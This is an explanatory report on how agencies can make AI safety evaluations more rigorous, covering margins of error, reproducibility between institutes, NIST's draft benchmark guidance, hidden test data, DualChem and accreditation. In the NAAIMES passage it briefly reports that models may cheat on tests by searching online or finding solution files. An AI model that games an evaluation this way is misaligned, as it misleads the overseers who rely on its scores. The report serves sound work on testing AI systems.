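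Even a successful laboratory trial would not establish the risk of an outbreak, since completing set tasks in an equipped laboratory is a long way from causing one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an informed judgement that no experiment could check.

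### How precise a score is

The third check is precision. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. An agency can often make its own rough estimate of the uncertainty.

Suppose a model gives 270 safe answers to 300 prompts, a score of 90 per cent. If the answers are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 3.4 points either way.

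However, test makers often write prompts in groups, such as 30 situations each worded in 10 ways. A model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely too, so these 300 prompts carry less information than 300 unrelated ones. Statisticians measure the similarity within groups as a correlation from 0 (answers in a group are no more alike than answers from different groups) to 1 (answers in a group are all the same). With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 prompts therefore give about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the margin of error rises to 6.5 points.

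The choice of calculation could change a release decision. A developer might have promised to release a model only if it is at least 85 per cent safe on prompts of this kind. The first calculation gives a range from 86.6 to 93.4 per cent, so the model passes. The second gives a range from 83.5 to 96.5 per cent, which extends below 85, so the test does not show whether the model meets the threshold.

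Even a perfect score has a margin of error. If a model fails none of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a service that handles a million such requests a day would have about 10,000 failures daily. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of trials, so testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even that result would apply only to requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for others.

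### These questions, or questions like these

The size of the margin should also depend on what the score measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, separates two meanings of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all possible questions of that kind. For safety, people nearly always want to know the generalized accuracy, because attackers aren't limited to the test's questions.

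Two hypothetical models show the difference. Each answers half the questions on a 100-question test correctly. Model P always gets the same 50 right and the other 50 wrong. Model Q has a 50% chance of getting each question right.

Asking each question many times reveals which model is which. P's results vary only between questions, and Q's vary only between attempts at the same question. If B is the variance between questions, W is the variance between attempts, n is the number of questions and k is the number of attempts at each, the margins of error are:

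- for benchmark accuracy, 1.96 × √(W / nk)
- for generalized accuracy, 1.96 × √((B + W / k) / n)

For P, B is 0.25 and W is 0. P's benchmark accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, with no margin. Its generalized accuracy has a margin of 9.8 points, which can be reduced only by adding new questions, not by repeating the same ones. For Q, B is 0 and W is 0.25, so ten attempts at each question cut both margins from 9.8 points to 3.1.

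Real AI models fall somewhere in between. To estimate the two kinds of variation, Keller and colleagues used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that the log odds of a correct answer are a − d. An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88 per cent chance of answering correctly at difficulty 0, a 50 per cent chance at difficulty 2, and a 12 per cent chance at difficulty 4. "Mixed" means that the method treats the questions' difficulties as a sample from a wider range and estimates how broad that range is. Because every AI model answers the same questions, each one's results help to estimate the difficulties used for all the others.

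Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). In *New Report*, a summary on its website, NIST explains that the common formula for the margin of error gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed model usually gives a narrower margin. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the exact questions in GPQA-Diamond but not on questions of that kind in general, so their ranking might change with a new set of questions.

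The method also revealed differences that average scores hide. A group of models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models tended to answer each question consistently, and the questions varied more in difficulty. On the arguments, a model more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A developer could fix the weakness on tables by studying the questions a model fails, but there is no fixed list of failures to study for the arguments.

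The extra precision depends on assumptions that an analyst has to check, such as how difficulty varies across questions. No formula can make up for a poor selection of questions. Virologists wrote the VCT's questions about problems they considered important, rather than drawing them at random from all possible laboratory problems, so a margin of error for the VCT applies only to similar questions by similar authors.

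### Whether another laboratory gets the same result

A margin of error does not cover mistakes in running a test, and the best way to find those is to have someone else run it. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes tried this by each testing Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), all three gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. Their scores differed by more than five points, even on such a simple test.

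The institutes then compared their code and the model's answers line by line. They traced the gap to the way their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent after the corrections, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. The American and British teams had reported margins of about half a point, so the mistake was about ten times the uncertainty they had calculated.

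On a reading test called SQuAD2.0, the teams' scores differed because of choices they made in testing. The American team spent more time improving its instructions to the model and scored 82.7. Singapore, with simpler instructions, scored 77.5, and the UK scored 73.3. All three scores are valid but measure slightly different things, so an agency that wants comparable scores has to specify how much effort testers may put into prompting.

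The institutes' network held its second and third exercises in 2025. The second included safety tests in ten languages, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The third, in July, covered agent tasks, in which models use tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both parts of the third exercise.

In the first part, Singapore led tests in nine languages of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked the verdicts. The judges disagreed with the people in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. A laboratory that relied on one of these judges could get the same wrong result every time, so if two laboratories use the same judge, their agreement is weak evidence that the result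 is correct.

In the second part, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two benchmarks of computer-security tasks on two models and varied the settings. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. On the easier benchmark, each model tried every task ten times. One model had a mix of successes and failures on 49 per cent of the tasks, and the other on 57 per cent. The uncertainty in the results fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that five attempts per task is a reasonable minimum for similar tests.

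The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Testers who looked only at the scores would have counted these as the models' failures. The write-ups also contradict each other on the effect of raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at a higher temperature while Model F was largely unaffected, but UK AISI's web summary has the two models the other way round.

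The first of the three exercises offers the clearest evidence about whether different laboratories get the same score, because the teams ran the same tests on the same model and published their results side by side. In the third, the teams mostly divided the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) reports that a search found no later published exercise. An agency that wants to know whether two laboratories would get the same VCT score will therefore probably have to arrange the comparison itself.

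### Whether the same laboratory gets the same result twice

A laboratory can also fail to reproduce its own result, because an agent may act differently each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's request for comments on its draft benchmark guide, presents evidence from 14 leading models and more than 500 benchmark runs. It describes agents that succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next under identical conditions. Some also failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

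An average score doesn't show how consistently an agent completes each task. Suppose one agent always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100, and another has a 70 per cent chance of completing each task. Both average 70 per cent. If testers run each task five times, the first agent will succeed in all five runs on 70 tasks, but the second will do so on only about 17 on average (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it is known to complete, but could not rely on the second for any task.

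The Princeton researchers compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. They call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that wrong answer keys especially distort measures of how well an agent's confidence predicts whether it will fail. An agent that gives a correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks from one customer service benchmark, nearly every agent's score on this measure improved.

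They recommend running each task several times and reporting how much the results vary, along with the worst failures. For a safety test, the worst result can matter more than the average. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

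## Publishing guidance before a formal standard exists

An agency that has found faults in a common test can publish guidance on how to run it better long before a committee agrees on a formal standard. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to write. NIST released the draft of its benchmark guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and gave the public 60 days to comment. NIST called the draft's practices preliminary and asked which were already established and which were still emerging.

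Guidance is also easier to change than a formal standard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page updated over time, listed a second public draft of the institute's advice on preventing the misuse of AI models by January 2025, about six months after the first.

The drawback is that nobody has to follow the advice, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agency took their objections seriously. Unlike a committee drafting an ISO standard, NIST did not have to reach consensus on AI 800-2. It also did not plan to publish the comments, so the easiest to find are those commenters posted themselves.

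Guidance can also remain a draft for a long time. NIST appears not to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, eight months after comments closed. The guidance that the international Network of AI institutes issued in July still linked to the draft. Anyone citing AI 800-2 should give its date and call it a draft, because the wording may change.

### The nine practices in NIST AI 800-2

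NIST wrote the guide mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI models. It covers automated benchmarks and has nine numbered practices in three parts. Princeton University's comment on the draft discusses them in order.

The first part covers choosing aims and benchmarks. Under practice 1.1, evaluators define what the test is for, including whether it should measure typical or extreme behaviour. A company choosing a model for customer service mostly needs to know how the model usually behaves, while a government worried about attacks needs to know the most harmful thing a model can do. NIST lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. Under practice 1.2, evaluators select benchmarks that fit the aim and consider whether the model may have seen the questions in training.

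The second part is about running the test. Practice 2.1, designing the protocol, covers most of the settings that can change a score. Evaluators have to weigh comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost, and how hard to push for the model's best performance. These aims often conflict. For example, giving two models the same prompt can make them simpler to compare but understate what one can do if the prompt suits the other better. NIST suggests sensitivity analyses, in which testers change a setting and measure how much the score changes. Practices 2.2 to 2.4 cover writing the code, running the test while tracking the results, and looking for bugs.

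The third part covers analysis and reporting. Practice 3.1 is to calculate the uncertainty from variation in the model's answers and from the choice of questions (NIST AI 800-3 gives more advanced methods). NIST warns that the resulting margin of error may not cover other influences, such as the format of the prompt. Practice 3.2 is to share the details of the test. Evaluators should consider publishing results for each question as well as the average. NIST also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 is to make qualified claims, which go no further than the evidence.

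### The practices applied to a published chart

NIST's own work provides a test case. In July 2026 its AI unit and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The lead chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares several models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model given a known software vulnerability can develop a working way to exploit it.

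Officials and journalists often pass on a chart without the report it came from. The table shows how much they would learn from the short description NIST attached to this chart.

| Practice | In the description | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Objective | The ability being measured | The decision that the result should inform |
| 1.2 Benchmark | Its name and what it tests | The number and difficulty of tasks; the chance that models saw them in training |
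| 2.1 Protocol | Nothing | Tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts, safeguards |
| 2.2 Code | Nothing | Version of the benchmark and software |
| 2.3 Running and tracking | Nothing | Exact model version, host and dates |
| 2.4 Debugging | Nothing | Checks for broken tasks and for cheating |
| 3.1 Statistics | 95 per cent confidence intervals | Whether the intervals apply to these tasks only or to similar ones too |
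| 3.2 Sharing | A success rate for each model | Results for each task |
| 3.3 Claims | The word "preliminary" in the title | How far this skill represents cyber ability in general |

The missing settings matter most to other testers, who could not repeat the test without them. A minister would have more use for the last row. According to the description, "Higher success rate indicates greater cyber capability", but an attacker also has to find vulnerabilities and move through a network unnoticed, and a model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

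A short description can't include everything, and publishing transcripts of successful exploits could help attackers, but two more sentences would fill the worst gaps. The first could give the number of tasks and attempts, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on. The second could explain what the intervals cover and state that the test leaves out the search for vulnerabilities.

### The Network's best practice document

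NAAIMES's July 2026 document follows the first two parts of NIST's draft almost step by step and often refers readers to the draft for detail. NAAIMES wrote its document for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations built, and assumed that these evaluators would use existing tests.

Its most specific advice is about capability elicitation. A tester who keeps changing the prompt until the score rises may end up with a prompt that works only on the questions used to adjust it. To avoid this, NAAIMES recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate sets. Testers use two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score.

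This method makes the final score less precise. For example, if a model answers half of the 322 questions in the original Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) correctly, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points on the full set but 11 points on a quarter of it. The score also could not be compared with published results for the whole test. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a smaller share is enough for adjustments when a benchmark is very large. For a small benchmark like the VCT, an agency could recommend using other virology questions to adjust the prompts and saving the whole VCT for the final score.

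NAAIMES also warns that models may cheat by searching for answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. Testers can switch off internet access where the task does not need it and scan transcripts for shortcuts. They should compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean the hosting company is running a degraded version of the model.

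The document doesn't cover agent tasks, red-teaming, uplift studies, the interpretation of results, expert assessments, how to build tests, or propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than what it can do. Leaving out propensity is a large gap for safety work, since worries about deception or discrimination are mostly about how a model tends to behave. NAAIMES also doesn't specify which practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

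There is also no equivalent of NIST's third part, on reporting. Canada's innovation department, ISED, covers that subject in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by Network members. ISED proposes that evaluators always state the purpose, method, model settings and limits of a test, along with any conflict of interest. It proposes that they withhold dangerous material, techniques for getting round safeguards and a large part of the test set. It also suggests sharing more with developers and trusted governments than with the public.

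An agency should ask for results on each question, because overlapping confidence intervals are only a rough guide to whether one model is better when both answer the same questions. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 74 to 89. If another model gets 87, their intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think it is better. That is a useful caution, but results on each question can show a difference even when the intervals overlap. Suppose the second model gets 90, with an interval from 83 to 94, and is right on every question that the first model got right. The intervals still overlap, but the models differ on only seven questions, and the second model is right on all seven. If the models were equally good, the chance that one of them would be right on all seven would be only 1 in 64.

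### The draft on uplift studies

NIST said in January 2026 that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. It published one such draft, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which uses "SI", the new federal term for AI. The public has 90 days to comment, until 22 February 2027, a month longer than for AI 800-2.

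Uplift studies need different advice from benchmarks because they have human participants, who learn, get tired and drop out. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies and found problems at every stage. The solutions they describe include standard libraries of tasks and evaluation software with version numbers. Research teams that took their tasks from the same library could compare results more easily. Version records would help when a study lasts for weeks and a developer updates the model halfway through.

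*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, builds on a framework from the social sciences with four questions about an experiment:

- Do the numbers show a real difference between the groups?
- Did the AI cause it?
- Do the tasks and measures represent the ability in question?
- Would the result hold for other people and in other settings?

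It also adds a principle about transparency and repeatability. An agency should ask the questions separately, because a study can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was strong on the question of cause but too small to settle whether there was a difference.

People who plan to comment on NIST's draft could use these questions as a checklist. They could also check whether the draft requires researchers who follow it to report both groups' success rates, the exact models used and the planned number of participants. Missing items are much easier to add now than after laboratories have designed their studies around the guide.

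### The industry's own guidance

The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on many of the same subjects. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, develop some of the models that the tests are meant to evaluate. Its report on capability assessments mainly describes members' practices.

The Frontier Model Forum connects tests to particular dangers more closely than NIST does. If a new model scores higher on biology benchmarks than every model the developer has already judged safe, the developer cannot clear it by comparison and moves on to a "bottleneck assessment". Experts identify what normally stops a novice from making a weapon, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and the developer tests whether the model removes that obstacle. If no obstacle seems to remain, the developer can run a "threat simulation", in which novices attempt a stand-in for a large part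 of the attack, with and without the model. The Forum admits that real assessments are often less orderly and may use several methods at once.

It also covers organisational matters that a guide to benchmarks can easily omit. It says developers should keep the people who assess a model suitably separate from those who build it, and decide who is accountable for acting on the results.

The Forum is less demanding in other ways. It accepts that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid", which leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The report does not cover the effectiveness of new safeguards, monitoring after release or assessments by third parties, so a company could follow it closely without letting an outsider check anything.

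The Forum and NAAIMES also differ on prompts. The Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques on every model being compared. NAAIMES wants testers to score all answers in the same way but would let the prompts differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. The Forum's advice suits a developer asking whether a new model is more capable than the last one, while NAAIMES's suits an evaluator asking how dangerous a model could be in skilled hands. An agency should state in its guide which of these purposes the guide is for, because a tester who confuses them may report a low score that reflects a badly chosen prompt.

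### Objections from civil rights groups and researchers

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tried out NIST's draft by testing whether language models that recommend houses would steer buyers of different races towards different neighbourhoods. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other civil rights and civil society groups signed, concludes that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first part of the draft, on what to measure. An evaluator could follow all nine practices, measure how accurately a model describes houses, and never discover that it steers buyers by race.

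The groups want evaluators to test for two kinds of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means a model gives different answers to identical requests from people who differ in race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means a group ends up worse off even though the model applies the same rule to everyone. The groups also ask for monitoring after release and for advice on what to do when a test reveals harm.

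NFHA staff checked the raw data by hand and found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that a company may withdraw the model an evaluator uses as a judge, which would break the test, so evaluators need a plan for replacing it.

Several of these requests are for NIST to "require" something, which it cannot do in a voluntary guide. A general guide also cannot list the harms of every industry. But NIST could ask anyone who tests a model for housing or lending to say whether they checked for discrimination and, if so, how. This would add little work, and readers would see at once if nobody had checked.

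Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a way to balance cost against uncertainty. They want every protocol to include repeated runs. They also consider transcripts essential for judging an agent's safety. When they had a language model check transcripts from a customer service benchmark against a set of rules, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores alone would not have shown. The researchers want claims about an agent to depend on how people will use it. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone.

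### Flexible guidance and its critics

Law professor Bryan Choi makes a more basic criticism in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025). He argues that NIST's software guidance does not work as a standard because it describes flexible processes and leaves each organisation to decide how much is enough. The same criticism applies to AI 800-2. One evaluator could consider the cost and choose one attempt per task, and another could choose ten. Both would have followed the guide, so a court or customer could not use it to judge whether an evaluation was done carefully.

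The main argument against precise rules is that they would go out of date or fit some tests badly. In the Network's joint exercise on computer security, five attempts per task seemed a reasonable minimum, but nobody has shown that the same number suits a test of virology or fraud. ISED adds that overly rigid reporting could encourage companies to game the rules or hold back new methods. A strict rule would also carry more authority than NIST's procedure can justify, since the agency did not have to win anyone's agreement.

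This reply is convincing for methods but much less so for disclosure. NIST can insist that a report state the number of attempts without knowing the ideal number. Anyone can check whether the report states it, and the same is true of the host, the reasoning effort and the safeguards. An agency's guide could therefore let evaluators choose their methods and explain their reasons, but allow them to claim to follow the guide only if they reported a fixed list of facts.

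Such a list would also help people who never run a test. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from the little-known Box Commons, points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer can check whether a report includes a sensitivity analysis, even if it cannot judge whether the analysis was adequate.

### Whether anyone follows the guidance

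The clearest evidence that AI 800-2 is being used comes from governments. Members of the Network met in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) wrote afterwards that their preliminary consensus reflected many of its AI unit's efforts, including AI 800-2. The Network then based its own document on the NIST draft. Australia's AI Safety Institute contributed to the Network's document, and *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, presents that document to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. ISED cites both the NIST draft and the Network's document.

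This shows that NIST's draft has influenced what other agencies recommend, but not that testers have changed what they do. The United States also belongs to the Network, so the Network's adoption of American ideas is weaker evidence than adoption by a group with no American members. NFHA's housing test is better evidence that an outside organisation can use the draft, though it is a single case.

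Comparable evidence for AI developers is hard to find. The Forum's report describes what its members already do, so their behaviour would match it whether or not it influenced them. A developer that starts to publish confidence intervals may have learned to do so from its own statisticians, or it may be responding to the EU's Code of Practice, which, as NAAIMES notes, requires evaluations to show validity and reproducibility.

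An agency can get better evidence by choosing a few practices that were rare before its guide came out, such as keeping a separate set of questions for the final score. It can then count how many developers reported them in the year before publication and the year after, and ask those that changed why they did. If few changed, it should also ask the others why they didn't. A summary or a training course may help testers who have never heard of the guide, and free software may help those who find it too expensive to follow. If testers think the guide is wrong, the agency needs to review its advice.

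## Running official tests and vouching for testers

An agency that runs a test itself chooses the questions, puts every model through the same procedure and publishes the scores. Developers who want to do well then have to pay attention to what it measures, so the agency does not have to persuade anyone to follow its guide. Alternatively, it can leave the testing to others and check that they are competent. Both approaches take more staff and money than writing guidance, and neither is much use unless people trust the agency to publish results that a company or a minister would dislike.

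### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have not seen. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two groups of volunteers. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and in return learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. Anyone who accepts the rules may take part. NIST says in its *FAQs* that it protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

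NIST promises in its *AITE Overview* to post the results of every submitted system and name the organisation that submitted it. That should stop a developer from entering the test privately and publicising only its good scores. The programme opened with three tests and one model, listed in *AITE Test Results* as "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Field | The model's task | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
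|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons) | Give the probabilities that an image shows one dot, two dots or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome | Decide whether software has correctly identified every listed variant in a small region | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

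The genome score shows why an official table needs a baseline. A model can err by rejecting a correct set of variants or by accepting a faulty one. Tossing a coin would produce each error half the time, for an average of 0.50. If NIST takes the plain average of the two error rates, as the measure's name implies, the example model's score of 0.56 is slightly worse than chance. A reader who saw only that score might think the model had some skill.

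The public safety measure depends on a judgement about which mistakes matter more. Suppose one model misses 10 per cent of emergencies and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of ordinary scenes, while another misses 4 per cent and raises false alarms on 8 per cent. With equal weights, both have a weighted error rate of 0.06. If a missed emergency counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the first model's rate is 0.092 and the second's is 0.044, so the agency that sets the weights decides which model ranks higher.

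Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described AITE as focused on safety analysis. The first three tests fit that description poorly, because none checks whether a model could help an attacker or escape its developer's control. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests in four phases, whose timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. Safety tests could use the same infrastructure, but someone would have to contribute them.

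### What hidden data does and does not prevent

Hidden test data keeps the answers out of a model's training and dangerous questions out of public view, but only while the agency controls who receives the questions. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and could keep a copy.

Developers can also learn from the scores alone. Suppose a company submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a test of 641 questions, and each version has a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. The standard error of each score is about 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 3.4 points too high on average. The company could advertise this as an improvement, even though it is due only to luck. An agency can prevent this by limiting how often each developer may submit, or by keeping a second set of questions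 for a final check.

Secrecy has a drawback too, since outsiders cannot check for wrong answer keys or badly chosen questions. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing a few sample questions and letting outside specialists inspect the rest in confidence. It could also publish the test's code, for instance in UK AISI's Inspect format, and withhold only the data.

Keeping a narrow test secret does not make it broader. NIST warns that results on AITE's few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement. As a neutral party, NIST does not choose which systems to test in these evaluations and tests only those their owners submit, so a developer that expects an embarrassing score can decline to enter.

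### Whether official tests changed what the industry measures

NIST's face recognition tests are the best precedent, because the agency has run them for more than two decades. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST tests it on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see, such as visa and police pictures. Since 2017 developers have been able to submit new versions throughout the year, though NIST limits how often.

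The tests recorded rapid progress. In 2014, the best software failed to find the right person in about 4 per cent of searches, and by 2018 in about 0.2 per cent. NIST attributed most of the improvement to neural networks, so the tests should not be credited with causing it.

NIST's tests probably did more to change what companies measured. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In 2019 NIST researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka studied 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. NIST went on to publish such differences routinely, so a company that wanted a good place in the rankings could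 no longer report overall accuracy alone. Academic criticism and public protest also pushed companies in this direction, and nobody can say exactly how much of the change was due to NIST.

Much of the tests' influence came from buyers. Governments were major customers for face recognition and could ask a supplier for its NIST results. In 2022 Virginia required its police to use only software that had reached 98 per cent accuracy on a relevant NIST test. But the tests don't measure how people use the software. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched a poor surveillance image to his driving licence photograph. A test on good photographs could not have shown whether detectives would treat such a match as proof.

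NIST tried to include the users in a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which it started in 2024. The pilot tested applications by checking that they could do what their makers said, attacking them, and having ordinary people use them. NIST chose harmless tasks that could stand in for serious ones. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, which resembles keeping a model from revealing dangerous information. The others planned meals and gave travel advice. Assessors then read and judged the conversations.

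AI developers show little sign of having adopted ARIA's approach. Its pilot used harmless tasks and few participants, and produced no ranking that companies could advertise or buyers could demand. Its results were also harder to judge than those of the face recognition tests, where a match is either right or wrong. AITE produces a ranking and has clear right answers but, like the older tests, doesn't include the people who use the technology. An agency that wants to influence safety testing would do well to repeat its test regularly, publish scores by name and persuade government buyers to ask for them. It should also run a smaller programme like ARIA to find out whether the scores reflect what happens when people use the systems.

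### DualChem and the vendor's role

An agency that lacks the staff to build a test can work with a company. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for legitimate research or to cause harm. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale signed in February 2025 with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute.

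According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. CAISSI and other government specialists then advised on the scope and on how to classify the questions. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions cover the design, synthesis, purification and checking of molecules, among other things. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but may not pay its partner, so the partner usually needs a commercial reason to take part.

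*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that Scale tested more than 30 models. On average, they answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent without a model and 48 per cent with one. The models helped them substantially, but they were not beginners, so the result does not show how much a complete novice would gain. The graduates also did worse with a model than the best models did alone, as the novices in Scale's earlier biology study often had.

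The more unusual finding is that models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and then answered it anyway. Scale's researchers found no tendency for refusals to become more common as the danger rose and the benefit fell, though they had expected one. The models' danger ratings also matched the experts' only weakly. Before treating that as a fault in the models, an agency should check how well the experts agreed with each other. Answering an ambiguous question is also not always a mistake, because a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists.

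Scale has several conflicts of interest. It offers both training data and testing, and its customers can include the developers whose models it tests. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. The people who write a secret test also learn what scores well on it, which would help anyone preparing training data. A company that sells tests also gains when a test reveals a problem that calls for more testing. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about.

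None of this shows that Scale skewed DualChem. But an agency should not have to rely on a vendor's good character. It can write the following conditions into the agreement:

- The vendor names its owners and the customers whose models it will test.
- Staff who know the questions do not work on training data in the same field.
- The agency or another contractor writes a fifth of the questions, and the vendor never sees them.
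- A second team marks a sample of the answers.

The questions the vendor has not seen are the most useful safeguard, because they let the agency measure what it could otherwise only suspect. If one company's models do much better on the vendor's questions than on the unseen ones, while its rivals' models do equally well on both, the agency has a reason to investigate.

Fenkell argued that governments need their own tests because models adapt to widely available ones, and Scale has kept the DualChem data private. But developers cannot easily adopt a test they cannot run. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published within weeks of DualChem, measured chemical risk with the 408 multiple-choice questions of WMDP-Chem, partly because that test is standardised and open to everyone. The models in its comparison scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent. The Beam developers had little time to consider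 DualChem, so their choice is not evidence of its quality, but it does show that a hidden test competes with open ones that developers can run themselves. If CAISSI wants DualChem to become common practice, it will have to offer developers a simple way to have their models tested.

### How accreditation works

An agency can also raise the quality of testing by accrediting laboratories, which means officially recognising that they are competent to carry out particular tests. Certification, by contrast, confirms that a product or an organisation meets a standard. The accreditation process is much the same whether a laboratory tests drinking water or encryption software.

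1. **A standard for laboratories.** ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for impartiality, staff skills, equipment, methods, records and the calculation of uncertainty. It applies to testing in any field.
2. **An assessor.** In the United States, NIST runs one accreditation programme, NVLAP, and private bodies run others. In the United Kingdom the national body is UKAS. These bodies follow a standard of their own and review each other's work, so that one country can accept another's certificates.
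3. **A scope.** The laboratory lists the exact tests for which it wants recognition. For an AI laboratory, an entry might be "Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only, version 2, safeguards off". Accreditation for that test would say nothing about the laboratory's skill at red-teaming.
4. **A visit.** Technical experts watch the staff at work, question them and trace past results back to the original records. The laboratory has to correct any faults before it gets its certificate.
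5. **Comparison tests.** An organiser sends the same item to several laboratories and compares their results.
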